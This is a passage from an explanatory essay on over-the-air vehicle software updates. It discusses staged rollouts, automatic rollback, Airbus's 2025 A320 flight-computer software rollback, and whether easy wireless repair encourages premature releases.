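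No company can test every combination, so it should send an update to a few cars first and wait. By 14 October, only four days after the first reports in FCA's own records, NHTSA had received over 200 complaints about the Jeeps, roughly one for every 120 cars. If FCA had started with 500 cars and their owners had complained at the same rate, it would have heard of about four cases, enough to stop the release before it reached the other 23,700.

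A small trial group will probably miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one car in 10,000 during the trial period, a group of 500 has only a 5% chance of containing an affected car. The company would need about 30,000 cars for a 95% chance. It should therefore enlarge the group in steps and include cars in both cold and hot places, since cars updated in May may not be driven in freezing weather until November.

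A company can also use a staged release to test whether a fix works, if it chooses the first cars at random. The cars still waiting for the update then serve as a comparison group on the same roads in the same weather. NHTSA had no such group in its phantom braking investigation. A staged release makes some owners wait longer for a safety fix, so the stages should last hours rather than weeks when a fault is as dangerous as Volvo's.

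Automatic rollback limits the harm from a bad release. The machine keeps the old software and returns to it if the new version fails a check, for example because a camera doesn't start or a processor keeps resetting. A car should normally wait until it is parked to roll back, because restarting a driving computer on a motorway is dangerous. Rollback can't help with a fault that the car doesn't detect, and it can't restore a board that the new software has burned out. It also brings back the problem that the update was meant to solve, but that problem can be much less dangerous than the new one, as when a Volvo loses its rear-view camera rather than its brakes.

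### The A320 flight computers

In November 2025 Airbus used a rollback to address a suspected interaction failure that involved no learned model. On 30 October a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet had pitched down without a command from the pilots. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records.

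The suspected cause was the ELACs, a pair of computers that control the elevators and ailerons. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines, describes a vulnerability to solar flares in one version of the computer, ELAC B, when it runs one version of the software, L104. Earlier software on the same computer is not vulnerable. Solar particles and cosmic rays can both flip a bit, but Belgium's space-weather centre, SIDC, notes that no burst of solar particles was in progress at the time and that most experts think a cosmic ray more likely.

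Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that software can detect and repair bits flipped by radiation, so an update without enough of this protection could make a computer more vulnerable. On the landing gear system of the larger A380, which Daniels helped develop, the software kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software could restore it from another. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind, and that no other computer cross-checked it, but calls this a guess.

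On 28 November Airbus told airlines to return to the previous software, L103+, before the next flight. European and American regulators made this mandatory the same day. On most aircraft, engineers could load the old software in place, which Airbus estimated would take three hours of labour. Where the computer or the aircraft didn't allow this, they had to replace both computers. Fortune (2025) put the number of jets needing new hardware at about 1,000, but Reuters soon reported that industry sources considered this too high (*Airbus eases estimate of A320 recall impact, sources say*, 2025). A replacement could be another ELAC B with the old software, so these aircraft did not necessarily get a better design.

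Airbus (2025) announced that by 1 December fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change. That is a completion rate of over 98% in three days, as high as Tesla's, and engineers made the changes by hand. Airlines had a strong incentive, since an affected aircraft couldn't carry passengers until they had fixed it. They also employ their own engineers, and the FAA (2026) could send its order directly to all known American owners and operators. A fix can therefore reach nearly every machine without a wireless connection, although regulators are unlikely to order two million family cars off the road over a weekend.

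Carmakers could copy some of the details. Airbus instructs engineers to read the part number of each computer before and after loading the software. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the current European order, also forbids airlines to put an affected computer back into a repaired aircraft. Without that rule, an airline could bring the fault back by installing an affected spare, and a garage could do the same with a car computer it had in stock.

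The rollback doesn't confirm the diagnosis. In July 2026 EASA still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Airbus could test its explanation by flipping the same bits in an ELAC B under both versions of the software, but by May it had released no further information, according to Daniels. Acting before the cause was certain still seems right, because the worst case was a movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's strength, and the remedy usually took a few hours. But the rollback also removed whatever L104 had added, and Airbus' list of modifications links L104 to a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard".

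### Whether easy repair encourages early release

Supporters of over-the-air repair have good evidence that it is fast. Rivian recalled 24,214 cars because their driver-assistance system could misidentify the vehicle ahead, and CBT News reported that an update had already fixed over 99% of them when the recall became public. CNN quoted Sean Kane, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that repair rates fall as cars age, which gives wireless updates an advantage. Stanford CIS also calls the high completion rate a huge benefit, but warns that software fixes for hardware problems can introduce new problems, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX.

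Critics worry that a company that can repair its cars overnight will release software too early. InsideEVs quoted a lawyer who saw no evidence that NHTSA had staff with the expertise to handle software issues, so the agency might not catch a careless release.

Bloomberg Law counted five over-the-air recalls in 2020 and 24 in 2024. These counts don't show whether careless releases caused the rise, because the growing amount of software in cars could also explain it, as could NHTSA's insistence since 2021 that safety updates need a recall.

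Over-the-air delivery shortens the time a company takes to repair a fault, but not the time it takes to find one. When Teslas braked for no reason in October 2021, drivers noticed within hours, and Tesla released a correction about a day after the first reports. When a Tesla hit someone in poor visibility in November 2023, seven months passed before the company started work on a better detector. Releasing software early is therefore much less risky for faults that drivers notice and can survive, such as a frozen map, than for faults they discover by crashing. Software that steers or brakes needs as much testing before release as it would if every correction required a workshop visit.

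Some evidence also supports the worry about weak hardware. AutoSoftToday reports that Ford needed five recalls over three years to deal with a fire risk from fuel injectors in nearly 700,000 vehicles, and added new injectors only in the fifth, in June 2025. NHTSA lists that recall, too, as still having no available remedy in February 2026. The software from the earlier recalls may have prevented some fires. If it did, Ford was right to release it but should have ordered parts much sooner.

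A software fix is a real repair if it removes the cause, as Tesla's new power-up sequence seems to have done for boards that were still healthy. If it only lets a machine keep working with a weak part, the part may keep weakening. NHTSA could ask any manufacturer that chooses such a fix to state in its recall report how many failures it expects each year, and to supply a replacement part if there are more.
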